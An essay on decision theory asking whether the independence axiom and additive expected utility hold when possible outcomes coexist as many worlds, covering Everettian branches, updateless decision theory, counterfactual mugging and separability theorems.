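# Expected utility when all the worlds exist: whether value must add up across branches

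## Expected utility, independence and the idea of coexisting worlds

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. For each option, the agent gives every possible outcome a value, multiplies that value by the outcome's probability, and adds the products. The best option is the one with the largest sum. In the usual applications, only one of the possible outcomes happens, as when a coin lands either heads or tails.

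Some physicists and philosophers think that many of the outcomes we usually call merely possible are real, each in its own world. Some decision theorists have also described agents that care about many worlds at the same time, whether or not those worlds exist. In both cases the outcomes all matter to the agent at once, and it is no longer obvious that adding their values is the right way to combine them. The doubt concerns the independence axiom of expected utility theory.

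### Lotteries and the independence axiom

A lottery, in decision theory, is a set of mutually exclusive outcomes with a probability for each. The word covers any risky prospect, from a raffle ticket to a surgical operation. Utility is a number that measures how desirable the agent finds an outcome. The expected utility of a lottery with outcomes O1, O2 and so on, and probabilities p1, p2 and so on, is

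EU = p1 × u(O1) + p2 × u(O2) + ...

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to assign utilities. An agent likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can measure how close Bangkok comes to Cardiff by offering the agent a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and varying the chance of Cardiff until the agent is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If this happens at a chance of 3/4, and we give Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. The end points are conventional. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff 5, then Bangkok has utility 4, and the agent's choices are the same. Utility in this sense summarizes preferences among lotteries and need not match any quantity of pleasure.

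The procedure assumes that the agent already values lotteries by their expected utility. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived this way of valuing lotteries from conditions on the agent's preferences. Modern statements of their theorem list four conditions. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity requires that if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it also ranks A at least as high as C. Continuity requires that if one lottery is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the first and third is as good as the second.

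The fourth condition, the independence axiom, requires that an agent prefer A to B if and only if it prefers "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C", for every C and every p above zero. Suppose a coin toss decides where the agent goes on holiday, and it must choose between two plans. On tails, it goes to Amsterdam under either plan. On heads, it goes to Cardiff under the first plan and to Bangkok under the second. Since the agent prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, it must prefer the first plan, and it must still prefer that plan if the tails outcome changes from Amsterdam to a week in hospital or a trip around the world.

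Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences meet these four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

Independence is the condition that makes preference linear in probability, as the holiday example shows. The agent is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If a lottery offers an even chance of Bangkok and Amsterdam, independence requires the agent to be indifferent to replacing Bangkok with that gamble, which gives a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam. Any lottery over the three cities can be reduced in this way to an equivalent chance of Cardiff, which is its expected utility. Shifting one percentage point of probability from Amsterdam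 to Cardiff therefore always adds 0.01, whatever else the lottery contains. An agent that met only the other three conditions could still rank lotteries consistently, but it could value the last percentage point, which turns near-certainty into certainty, more than the others.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern never wrote down the independence axiom. *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995) traces the omission to a technical choice. Von Neumann and Morgenstern applied probabilities to whole classes of equally good lotteries, which makes sense only if swapping one lottery for an equally good one never changes the value of a mixture. That requirement is already a form of independence. The economist Jacob Marschak and the mathematician John Nash first published the axiom in 1950. It has since drawn much of the criticism aimed at expected utility, and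 many rival theories start by weakening it.

Wei Dai (2009) wrote in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, that the axiom lets an agent work out the utility of a choice in one possible state of the world without considering what the same choice does in the others. Dai found this natural "if only one possible world is actual", a condition that the following cases put in doubt.

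### Ways in which worlds may coexist

Here, "world" means any one of a set of histories that coexist, or that an agent values jointly, whatever the reason for grouping them.

The best-known case comes from quantum mechanics. Before a measurement, the quantum state assigns each possible result a number, its amplitude. Physicists predict what they will see using the Born rule, under which the probability of a result is the squared magnitude of its amplitude. If two results have amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8, their probabilities are 0.36 and 0.64. In the Everett, or many-worlds, interpretation, both results occur. The quantum state separates into branches that no longer noticeably interfere with one another, and an observer in each branch sees one result.

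The squared amplitude of a branch is its weight. How this weight relates to probability is a long-standing puzzle, because every outcome occurs. In *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, Sebens and Carroll (2014) consider an observer who has not yet registered the result after the branches have split. They argue that the observer should not count the branches and treat them as equally probable, which would give each a probability of one half in the example above. Here, the weights are the numbers by which an agent would multiply the value of each branch if it followed expected utility theory in the usual way.

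A very large universe would contain coexisting worlds even without quantum mechanics. If space is infinite, or vastly larger than the observable part, and matter is arranged in sufficiently varied ways across it, then some remote regions closely resemble this one, and in others history diverged at some point. These regions have no amplitudes, so the obvious weight for a kind of history is the share of regions in which it occurs, although that share is hard to define if there are infinitely many regions.

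The broadest proposal is the physicist Max Tegmark's Level IV multiverse, in which every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. There is no agreed way to weight these structures, either by a physical law or by counting regions. An agent that took the proposal seriously would need preferences over all of mathematics, or at least over the parts that depend on its decisions.

### Caring about many worlds without believing in them

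All three proposals are contested. But the problem of combining value across worlds does not depend on them, because an agent can care about several worlds without believing that more than one exists.

Wei Dai (2009) described such an agent in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The agent is an AI, a decision algorithm with access to its own source code, and Dai represented worlds as programs that may call it. The algorithm comes with a list of programs it cares about and preferences over how they run. If several programs call it with the same input, it returns the same output in all of them, so a single decision affects many worlds at once. The agent considers all these effects together and chooses the output it expects to be best overall.

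The approach became known as updateless decision theory because it omits the usual step of updating on an observation, in which an agent sets the probability of every world the observation excludes to zero and scales up the rest. An updateless agent can still learn in the practical sense, because its output can vary with its input. In Dai's example, balls are drawn one at a time, without replacement, from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls, and the agent states the probability of red before each draw. The best rule, which gives the same answers as Bayesian updating, is to name the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. That fraction is 1/2 at first, then 4/9 if the first ball was red.

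*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes two versions of Dai's formalism. In the first, the agent waits for an input and then works out the best output for it. In the second, the agent works out the best complete mapping from inputs to outputs beforehand, then looks up the output when it receives an input. Such a mapping is a policy, which fixes an action for every observation the agent might make. Here, an updateless agent is one that picks the best policy over all the worlds it cares about and keeps to it even after its observations have excluded some of them.

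The two kinds of agent choose differently in a thought experiment that Vladimir Nesov introduced in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a being that predicts choices reliably and never lies, tosses a fair coin. In Dai's version, if the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. (Nesov's original swaps heads and tails.) The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the money.

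Dai starts the agent with $100 and sets utility equal to the final balance. If Omega's predictions are always right, the two policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Balance on heads | Balance on tails | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | $0 | $10,100 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = $5,050 |
| Refuse when asked | $100 | $100 | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = $100 |

Paying is better by $4,950, the same figure Nesov reached. Even if Omega is fallible, the policy of paying is better at these stakes whenever it raises the chance that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point.

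The updateless agent therefore pays. An agent that updates sees that the coin has landed heads, gives the tails world a probability of zero, and keeps its $100, since paying now brings it nothing. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry on *updateless decision theory*, the two most common decision theories both refuse at this point, although an agent following either would have seen the value of agreeing if someone had asked it before the toss. (Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they cause, evidential decision theory by what they are evidence for.)

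Many people feel that the refusers are right and that the bet is already settled. Nesov strengthened this feeling with a postscript asking readers to assume that the coin is deterministic and gives the same result in the overwhelming majority of quantum branches. Under that assumption, almost no branch contains anyone who receives the $10,000, and anyone who still pays does so for the sake of a world that, physically, hardly exists.

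Whether the agent should pay also depends on which other worlds it takes into account. One reader of Nesov's post proposed a rival being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. The policy of paying then gains 4,950 × (1 − p) dollars on average and the policy of refusing gains 10,000 × p, so refusing is better once p exceeds about one third. An updateless agent therefore should not always pay. The better policy depends on the weights given to the worlds, which raises the question of what those weights are.

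### Weights as degrees of caring

In an ordinary lottery the weights are probabilities, which most people read as degrees of belief. This reading fits the mugging badly. When Omega asks for the money, the agent knows that the coin has landed heads. If its weights expressed its current beliefs, they would be 1 and 0, yet it still multiplies the value of the tails world by one half. That half can be described as a belief the agent held before the toss, but the agent keeps using it to choose after giving up the belief. It seems more accurate to say that the agent cares about the two worlds equally.

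As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out, the formalism of expected utility does not require its probabilities to be degrees of belief, and von Neumann and Morgenstern took them to be objective chances. A world's weight enters the calculation only by multiplying that world's utility. Doubling the weight and halving the utility (measured from a fixed zero) changes none of the agent's choices, so we cannot tell from behaviour alone how strongly the agent believes in a world and how much it cares about that world.

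Dai argued for the caring interpretation in a later post, *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), where he compared it with three others. On the first, only one world is real, and probabilities are beliefs about which one it is. On the second, all the worlds are real, and probabilities are beliefs about which one the agent is in. On the third, worlds are real to different degrees, and probabilities measure the degree. Dai objected that the probabilities are arbitrary on all three. Before an agent has observed anything, its probabilities ought to express complete ignorance, but any particular assignment already contains information. For instance, if each world is weighted by how often a universal computer would generate it from random input, the weights depend on which computer is chosen. Arbitrariness is less of a problem if the weights express how much the agent cares about each world,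 because people generally accept that values can be arbitrary in a way that beliefs should not be. This argument is fairly modest. Dai himself allowed that it may only turn one hard problem into another hard problem about values, and someone who thinks that a fact determines the weights, as squared amplitudes might, need not accept it.

One obvious worry is that if the weights are up to the agent, it could put all of them on worlds where everything turns out well, and then spend its savings on lottery tickets. A reply in the discussion under Dai's post is that most people would not rush out to buy tickets even if they saw a watertight proof that all possible worlds are real. This suggests that they already care more about simple, orderly worlds than about ones arranged to suit them. But the reply only describes what people do care about, and leaves open whether someone with stranger weights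 would be making a mistake.

Under any of these readings, the agent in Dai's example still multiplies and adds. It chooses between the pair of balances ($0, $10,100) if it pays and the pair ($100, $100) if it refuses. An agent that dreads an empty account might refuse, and the sum can represent this by giving $0 a very low utility. But an agent might instead object to the pair as a whole, for example because the two worlds are so unequal, or because money is lost in one so that more can be gained in the other. A sum with one term for each world cannot express that objection, since it concerns neither world taken alone. Dai's formalism can express it because it assigns utility to the entire list of world histories.

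If the toss makes only one world real, such an objection looks confused, because there is no pair of worlds to object to. If both worlds exist, or if the agent cares about both as though they did, the objection is harder to dismiss, and simply adding the worlds' values needs a justification.

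## The argument that exclusive outcomes cannot affect each other's value

For ordinary lotteries, the usual justification is that the outcomes exclude one another. An agent that tosses a coin to decide between Cardiff and Amsterdam will visit only one of them, so neither visit can make the other better or worse. Von Neumann and Morgenstern made this point in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). In the third edition (1953), as quoted by Fishburn and Wakker, they write that the alternatives in a lottery are "mutually exclusive, so that no possibility of complementarity and the like exists". Two goods are complements if having one makes the other more valuable, as with a left and a right shoe, and substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, as with apples and pears.

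Von Neumann and Morgenstern used the remark to support a condition weaker than independence, that a mixture of a better and a worse lottery should lie between the two in value. The economist Paul Samuelson used it to defend independence itself. *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (Moscati 2016) describes him as at first a severe critic of expected utility. The statistician Leonard Savage won him over in correspondence in 1950, initially with an argument about bookmaking. Samuelson then found a reason he considered more convincing. In *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom* (1952), he attributed his acceptance of the axiom to "much brooding over the magic words" *mutually exclusive*.

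*Univariate Versus Bivariate Strong Independence* (Selden 2013) summarizes the reasoning. A coin must come up either heads or tails, never both. So if an agent finds two lottery tickets equally good, it has no reason to prefer one of them when each is combined with the same third ticket by a coin toss.

### The steps of the argument

The argument rests on two premises:

1. Exactly one outcome of a lottery will occur.
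2. One good can change the value of another only if the agent gets both.

It follows that an outcome that does not occur cannot change the value of the one that does. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and must choose between "A on heads, C on tails" and "B on heads, C on tails". If the coin lands tails, the agent gets C under either plan. If it lands heads, the agent gets A or B, and C does not occur. The plan with A is therefore just as good as the other on tails and better on heads, so the agent should prefer it whatever C is, as independence requires.

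An example with shoes shows how much depends on the outcomes being exclusive. A barefoot agent values a left shoe at 1, a right shoe at 1, a hat at 5, a hat together with a right shoe at 6, and a pair of shoes at 30. The agent chooses either a left shoe or a hat as its first prize, and the second prize is a right shoe in either case.

| What the agent receives | First prize is a left shoe | First prize is a hat |
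|---|---|---|
| One of the two prizes, with equal chances | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 |
| Both prizes | 30 | 6 |

In the lottery, the agent should choose the hat, because it will never hold both shoes. If it receives both prizes, it should choose the left shoe.

Independence allows goods to be complements when a person receives them together. *The Early Debates*, part of HET Website's online history of economic thought, gives an example. One travel agency gives away tickets to Paris and another gives away tickets to London, and a customer prefers Paris. Both agencies then announce that one customer in five will get vouchers for London theatres instead of a ticket. The customer should still go to the Paris agency, even though the vouchers would go well with a trip to London, because nobody who wins the vouchers also wins a ticket.

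Economists already knew a condition of the same form for goods that a consumer has all at once. It requires that preference between two bundles with some items in common should not depend on what those common items are. The agent with the shoes and the hat sensibly violates it. Fishburn and Wakker point out that this condition is mathematically identical to Savage's "sure-thing principle", his version of independence for situations where no probabilities are given. Whether the condition is reasonable therefore depends on whether the agent gets the items together or as alternatives, which the mathematics does not specify.

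### What changes when the outcomes coexist

If both results of a measurement occur, in different branches, the premise that exactly one outcome will occur is false of the multiverse as a whole. In *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, Wei Dai raised the problem for a wider class of cases, those involving uncertainty about where or when one is in the world rather than about what the world is like. In these cases of indexical uncertainty, the other places where the agent might be are real, and things happen there too.

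The premise that goods must be had together still gives independence some support. If a left shoe is in one branch and the right shoe is in another, nobody can wear the pair. A defender of independence could argue that goods in different branches are effectively exclusive, since no one enjoys them both. The strength of this reply depends on how the two branches might affect each other, and Dai distinguished two ways.

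One is physical interaction, in which events at one location cause events at the other. Suppose two people in neighbouring rooms each decide whether to take a vaccine, and the disease can spread between the rooms. Whether one of them stays healthy then depends partly on what the other does, so the consequence of a choice in one room can't be specified without the choice in the other.

The other is interaction in preference, where what the agent wants at one location depends on what happens elsewhere, even if nothing passes between the two. For example, an agent might want a great poem to survive somewhere. If it survives in one branch, saving it in another matters less to this agent, although no reader will ever see both copies. The consequences in each branch are clear, but their utility depends on what happens in the other.

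Everettian branches barely interact physically, so nobody can bring the two shoes together. But an agent can still have preferences about the branches as a group.

Worlds can also be linked through agents' decisions, without physical contact, as with Omega's payment in the counterfactual mugging. The first comment under Dai's post argued that such links undermine independence for every kind of uncertainty, because agents in different possible worlds can in effect trade with one another. Suppose that a fair coin decides which of two agents will come to exist. Whichever exists can produce either 1 unit of what it wants or 3 units of what the other wants. Each can expect 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 units of what it wants if both would serve themselves, and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 units if both would serve each other.

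This is a good reason to evaluate whole policies, but a weak one to stop adding. Each agent's expected gain is still a sum with one term for each world, as long as each term includes everything the joint policy brings about in that world. Another commenter similarly replied that someone whose possible futures interact has represented them wrongly. But a better description of the consequences does not help when the agent's preferences make the value of one outcome depend on the others.

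### The vaccine case

Dai illustrated interaction in preference with a game. Someone copies you while you sleep, and you and your copy wake in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to receive a vaccine that works. Since you are both in the same situation and reason the same way, you will press the same button.

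Dai did not specify how likely each vaccine is to work. Suppose exactly one of them works, and each is equally likely to be that one.

| Button | If only vaccine A works | If only vaccine B works | Chance that at least one is protected | Expected number protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both protected | Neither protected | 1/2 | 1 |
| B | Neither protected | Both protected | 1/2 | 1 |
| C | Original protected | Copy protected | 1 | 1 |

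C is the best choice because it achieves your goal with certainty. But it is no better for either person considered alone, since each has a 1/2 chance of protection under every button, and the expected number of people protected is always 1. C is better only because of how it combines the two results, which rules out the case where neither of you is protected.

The value of getting vaccine A depends on what your counterpart gets. Suppose you instead treat "I get vaccine A" as an outcome with a fixed value, and your location as an ordinary uncertainty, with a 1/2 chance that you are the original. By symmetry, getting vaccine A is as good for you as getting vaccine B. Button C then looks like a lottery that gives you one or the other with equal chances, and independence implies that this lottery is exactly as good as getting vaccine A for certain, which is wrong given your goal.

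One can avoid the mistake by describing the outcome for both people at once, as in "both of us get vaccine A". But then each button's outcome is the same whether you are the original or the copy, so the probability of being one or the other no longer affects the decision. The only remaining uncertainty is which vaccine works. Those two possibilities do exclude each other, and nothing in the case prevents you from calculating an expected utility over them.

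The example depends on the goal that Dai stipulated. If you wanted as many people protected as possible, you would be indifferent among the three buttons, and adding up the value at each location would give the right answer. The case therefore shows that an agent can have non-additive preferences across coexisting locations without being confused, but not that an agent should have them.

### Whether the argument works even for one world

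Many critics of independence assumed that only one outcome is real and still rejected the argument from exclusivity, because they thought people can reasonably care about what might have happened. The economist Maurice Allais was an early critic. Mongin (2019) argues in *The Allais paradox* that Allais intended his famous choices between lotteries as a criticism of expected utility as a standard for rational people, although later researchers treated them mainly as evidence about behaviour.

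HET Website gives a simple case of this kind. The two travel agencies now offer a free showing of a film set in Paris instead of the theatre vouchers. A customer who had a chance of a trip to Paris and won the film instead may spend the whole showing resenting their bad luck. A customer who could only have won a trip to London may enjoy it. The film is therefore worth less at the Paris agency, and a customer who would choose a guaranteed trip to Paris over a guaranteed trip to London might still choose the London agency.

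A defender can say that the two customers receive different outcomes. One watches the film in a bad mood and the other in a good mood, and moods are part of what actually happens. If we list "a disappointing evening at the cinema" and "a pleasant evening at the cinema" as different outcomes, the customer's choice no longer violates independence. This seems right for disappointment, which people really feel.

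The economist Peter Diamond raised a harder case in a 1967 comment on John Harsanyi's theory of social welfare. Suppose two students, Ann and Bob, equally deserve the only scholarship, and it is equally good for either to get it. Independence then implies that tossing a coin between them is no better than giving it to Ann, because replacing "Bob on tails" with the equally good "Ann on tails" should not change the value of the toss. Diamond thought this kind of procedure could be better, since it gives the second person a fair chance. If Ann were a slightly stronger candidate, the toss could still seem better than giving the scholarship directly to either student, which would violate even the weaker condition that von Neumann and Morgenstern drew from exclusivity.

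Here too, a defender can redescribe the outcomes, so that "Ann wins a fair draw" differs from "Ann gets the scholarship without a draw". The draw is an actual event, so this seems a legitimate difference. But the draw is fair because Bob could have won it, so a defender who includes its fairness in the description admits that something that did not happen affects the value of what did. The new outcomes are also hard to use in the theory. Independence applies to every combination of outcomes and probabilities, including one in which "Ann wins a fair draw" has a probability of 1, but a draw that Ann is certain to win is not fair.

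The philosophers Richard Bradley and H. Orri Stefánsson accept that one outcome can affect the value of another even when the two cannot both occur. In *Counterfactual Desirability* (2017), they extend an existing decision theory so that an agent's desires can concern what would have happened as well as what does happen. Agents with preferences like those in Allais's and Diamond's examples can then count as maximizing expected desirability, but the desirability of what happens may vary with what would have happened otherwise.

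Someone who finds these objections convincing has little reason to think that value must add up across outcomes that coexist. If an unrealized alternative can affect the value of an actual outcome, a real event in another branch presumably can too. Someone who rejects the objections because unrealized alternatives do not exist, and so cannot matter, needs another reason to ignore the other branches, which do exist.

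Independence could hold without the argument from exclusivity, which is only one defence of it. Savage illustrated his principle with a businessman who would want to buy a property if the Republican candidate won the next election, and would also want to buy it if the Democrat won. He should therefore buy it without waiting for the result. If each candidate wins in some branches, this advice still looks sound, provided that what he wants in each branch does not depend on what happens in the others. It would fail if he wanted to own the property in some branches but not in all of them. Many people's concern for others may also be independent of what happens in other branches. If the value of each life depends only on how that life goes, lives in other branches do not affect it.

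### Making the branches exclusive again

One can also defend independence by arguing that coexisting branches are exclusive in the sense that matters for choice. In the simplest version of the argument, all the branches may exist, but only one of them is mine. Which one is mine becomes uncertain in the interval that Sebens and Carroll consider, after the branches have split and before the experimenter has seen the result. She may know the whole quantum state and still not know which branch she is on. For her, "I am on the branch with result up" and "I am on the branch with result down" exclude each other, just as heads and tails do.

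This uncertainty comes too late for many decisions. An experimenter who must decide before the measurement whether to bet on the result already knows that both results will occur and that a different successor of hers will see each one. Sebens and Carroll accept that she has nothing to be uncertain about at this stage if she knows the quantum state and the laws, but they think there are still rules for rational decisions. Even after the measurement, the uncertainty depends on how we interpret the state. The same mathematical expression can describe one experimenter beside a device that has branched, or two identical experimenters beside two devices. Sebens and Carroll assume that there are two experimenters.

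Adlam (2024) raises a deeper objection in *Against Self-Location*. Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is can base a sensible estimate on the biological processes that determined when they woke. But when one of two identical copies wonders which copy she is, she has no such basis for an estimate, because no process placed "her" in one body or the other. Beyond the facts about what happens to each copy, there are no physical facts for her degrees of belief to track.

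Adlam concludes that, for practical purposes, these degrees of belief only record how much the agent cares about each copy. She adapts an example from the philosopher David Albert. Someone makes five copies of a sleeping person and randomly assigns them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. Each copy receives food in proportion to its number, so after a year their bodies differ greatly in mass. When they wake, and before they learn their size, all the copies must make the same bet about which number they have. If they want to maximize their total winnings, they should bet on 1, because two of the five copies would win. If they value each copy's winnings in proportion to its mass, they should bet on 10. (If mass is proportional to the number, the copy with 10 has 10/18 of the total mass, and the two copies with 1 have 2/18 between them.) They could not find out by experiment which bet is correct,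 because the answer is determined by their aim.

One could object that degrees of belief should be accurate whether or not anyone bets on them. Adlam replies that accuracy raises the same difficulty, because we must first decide whose beliefs we want to be accurate. If she is right, the "probability" of being on a branch is a weight on something that really happens there, so the goods on different branches still exist together. Someone who thinks there are correct degrees of belief about one's location, as Sebens and Carroll do, can resist this conclusion, but would still need to explain why being on one branch should determine how an agent values what happens on all of them.

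Wilson (2013), in *Objective Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, offers a more thorough way to restore exclusivity. Philosophers usually treat the whole Everettian multiverse as one possible world with the branches as its parts, a view Wilson calls Collectivism. He prefers Individualism, on which each branch is a separate possible world and different branches are alternative possibilities. Everything in the multiverse still exists on his view, but "actual" works like "here", so when people in a branch talk about the actual outcome, they mean the outcome in their own branch.

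Wilson also takes branches to run in parallel and never share a past, though two branches may match perfectly until a measurement and differ afterwards. An experimenter therefore belongs to a single branch from the start, and before the measurement she can be uncertain about what will happen in it. This avoids the timing problem that Sebens and Carroll face. If Wilson is right, anyone in the multiverse who says that exactly one outcome will be actual is correct.

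Wilson thinks quantum mechanics is compatible with both Individualism and Collectivism, and that we should choose whichever gives the better overall theory. He favors Individualism mainly because it makes sense of objective probability. That may be a good reason to adopt it, but if Individualism is adopted for that reason, it is a weak basis for an argument about value. Calling the other branches non-actual changes nothing in the multiverse. The people in them are as real as before, and Wilson's use of "actual" gives no reason to think that their lives matter less.

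Both proposals are more useful to an agent that cares only about itself. On Wilson's view, such an agent has one future and can treat the possible results as competing accounts of it. An impartial agent cares about all branches, so finding out which one it occupies would not change how much it cares about the others. If "actual" means something like "here", an agent that ignored the non-actual branches would be ignoring people because of where they are, which is incompatible with impartiality.

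In the vaccine case, let q be your degree of belief that you are the original. Your chance of protection under button A is 1/2. Under button C it is q × 1/2 + (1 − q) × 1/2, which is also 1/2 for any q. So no view about which person you are can give you a reason to press C. Wilson's proposal does not help either, because you and your copy live in the same world and are not alternatives to each other. You have a reason to press C only when you consider what happens to both people together.

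## When value adds across worlds

In the vaccine case, button C is best because of what the two people receive between them. We can describe such preferences in general with the utility function over whole lists of world histories from *Towards a New Decision Theory*. We can write it as U(E1, E2, E3, ...), where E1 is the history of the first world, E2 the history of the second, and so on. The list (E1, E2, E3, ...) is a multiverse state.

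U can combine the histories in any way at all. Dai pointed out a special case. If what the agent wants in each world does not depend on what happens in the others, its preferences split into a weight for each world and a utility for each world's history. If the utility function u is also the same for every world, the agent ranks multiverse states by

w1 × u(E1) + w2 × u(E2) + ...

This is the expected utility formula with worlds in place of possible outcomes. Some preferences can be represented by a sum with one term for each world but not by this formula, because the terms can come from different utility functions.

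### Separability across worlds

Dai later stated independence as a condition on worlds in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009). Let A and B be possible outcomes in one world, and C and D possible outcomes in another. An agent that prefers A with C to B with C must also prefer A with D to B with D, just as the agent that preferred Cardiff on heads had to prefer it whatever happened on tails.

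With more than two worlds, the condition must cover groups of worlds as well as single ones. Preferences are separable across worlds if the ranking of possible outcomes in any group of worlds does not depend on what happens in the other worlds.

Every preference that a sum can represent is separable. Suppose the value of a state (E1, E2) is f1(E1) + f2(E2), and compare (A, C) with (B, C). Since f2(C) appears on both sides, it cancels, and the preference depends only on f1(A) and f1(B). Replacing C with D doesn't change the preference, because f2(D) cancels too.

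Most possible preferences are not separable. If each of two worlds can contain either an apple or an orange, there are four multiverse states and 24 ways to rank them without ties. Only 8 of these rankings are separable, and the share falls quickly as worlds are added. Yet Dai thought that human preferences about possible worlds are close to separable, leaving aside uncertainty about one's location, and he wondered why. Nesov suggested that people treat distant consequences as unrelated because they cannot work out precisely how those consequences bear on one another. Dai replied that a short program could generate a pseudorandom ranking. Such a ranking would contain very little information but still have little independence, so a lack of information cannot be the whole explanation.

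### The representation theorem

It is harder to show that separable preferences always fit a sum, and in general they do not. The economist Gérard Debreu found conditions under which they do. Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, published the following year, proved a theorem that applies to any objects with several components, such as bundles of goods. For worlds, the conditions are as follows:

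1. The agent can rank all multiverse states consistently, and the ranking is continuous, so that a small enough change in the histories never reverses a strict preference.
2. The ranking is separable for every group of worlds.
3. At least three worlds matter to the agent, in the sense that a change in that world alone can make a state better or worse.

An agent that meets these conditions ranks multiverse states by a sum f1(E1) + f2(E2) + ... + fn(En), with one continuous function for each world. Wakker (1988) proved a slightly more general version of this result in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*. The sum is also close to unique. Broome (2017) explains in *The Separability Theorems* that all the sums representing the same ranking are increasing linear transforms of one another. We can multiply every term by the same positive number and add a constant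 to each, but we cannot rescale one world's term alone.

The economist W. M. Gorman showed in 1968 that we don't need to assume separability for every group. Roughly, if two overlapping groups are each separable, then so are the worlds they share, the worlds that belong to only one of them, and the two groups combined. So with three worlds, we only need to check the group of worlds 1 and 2 and the group of worlds 2 and 3.

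The theorem needs three worlds because separability is a weak condition when there are only two. Suppose an agent measures the welfare of each of two worlds by a number and adds the numbers, but counts the worse-off world twice. More welfare in either world is always an improvement, so the preference is separable. The agent values both (4, 1) and (2, 2) at 6, and both (2, 4) and (6, 1) at 8. If a sum represented these preferences, we would have

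f1(4) + f2(1) = f1(2) + f2(2)

f1(2) + f2(4) = f1(6) + f2(1)

Adding the two equations and cancelling the common terms gives f1(4) + f2(4) = f1(6) + f2(2). The agent would therefore have to be indifferent between (4, 4) and (6, 2), but it values them at 12 and 10 respectively.

For two worlds we therefore need another assumption, the Thomsen condition, which requires that whenever two indifferences cancel in this way, the third also holds. Debreu based his proof on a geometrical result about three families of parallel lines in a plane. G. Thomsen had first proved this result under stronger assumptions. Wakker also gives a single condition, triple cancellation, that can replace both separability and the Thomsen condition when there are two worlds.

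With three worlds, the problem appears without any extra condition. Suppose the agent adds the welfare of the three worlds, counting the worst-off one twice, and chooses between (9, 1) and (5, 4) in the first two. If the third world has welfare 0, the totals are 10 and 9, and the agent prefers (9, 1). If the third world has welfare 10, the totals are 21 and 23, and the agent prefers (5, 4). The agent's ranking of what happens in the first two worlds depends on the third, so separability fails.

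The theorem fails without continuity. In an example adapted from Wakker, there are three worlds, each of which goes badly (−1), tolerably (0) or well (1). The agent looks first at the third world and uses the other two only to break ties. To break a tie, it adds the scores of the first two worlds, except that it prefers (1, 0) to (0, 1), although both add up to 1. It is therefore indifferent between (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The agent's preferences are separable, but no sum represents them, because any sum that matched these two indifferences would make (1, 0) exactly as good as (0, 1).

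The example is possible because the histories come in steps, so the agent cannot make one world slightly better to offset a small difference in another. Wakker notes that when there are finitely many histories, it takes an infinite list of conditions to guarantee that value adds across worlds, and there is no straightforward way to test them all. But only some of the worlds need to allow fine adjustments. In *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not*, Gonzales shows that two such worlds are enough if both separability and the Thomsen condition hold. Without the Thomsen condition, at least three are needed.

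Two other assumptions are harder to justify for worlds than for bundles of goods. One is that the number of worlds is finite, whereas an infinite universe or Tegmark's Level IV multiverse would contain infinitely many. The other is that the agent can rank every combination of histories, including some that physics excludes. For example, if both possible results of a measurement occur, physics excludes a multiverse in which every branch records the same result, and an agent might reasonably have no opinion about how good that multiverse would be.

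### From a sum to weights

The theorem gives a separate function for each world, but not weights. We can write a term such as f1(E1) as w1 × u1(E1) for any positive weight w1, because a larger weight with a proportionally smaller utility leads to the same choices.

A commenter on Dai's post described an agent that likes bananas twice as much as apples, so it is indifferent between an apple and a 50% chance of a banana. The commenter suggested that the agent might as well believe the chance is 20% and like bananas five times as much as apples, since 0.5 × 2 and 0.2 × 5 are both 1. The commenter also suspected that this could cause inconsistencies elsewhere. It does if the agent now likes bananas five times as much everywhere, because it would then give up four apples for a banana when both are certain. To leave every choice unchanged, we have to rescale the utility of everything in each world,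 as in the table below. An apple has utility 1 in the original version, and receiving nothing has utility 0 in both versions.

| | Weight | Utility of an apple | Utility of a banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana world, original | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Other world, original | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Banana world, rescaled | 0.2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Other world, rescaled | 0.8 | 0.625 | 1.25 |

A guaranteed apple is still worth 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1, and a 0.2 chance of a banana is still worth 0.2 × 5 = 1. The rescaled agent makes all the same choices as the original, but an apple now has a different utility in each world.

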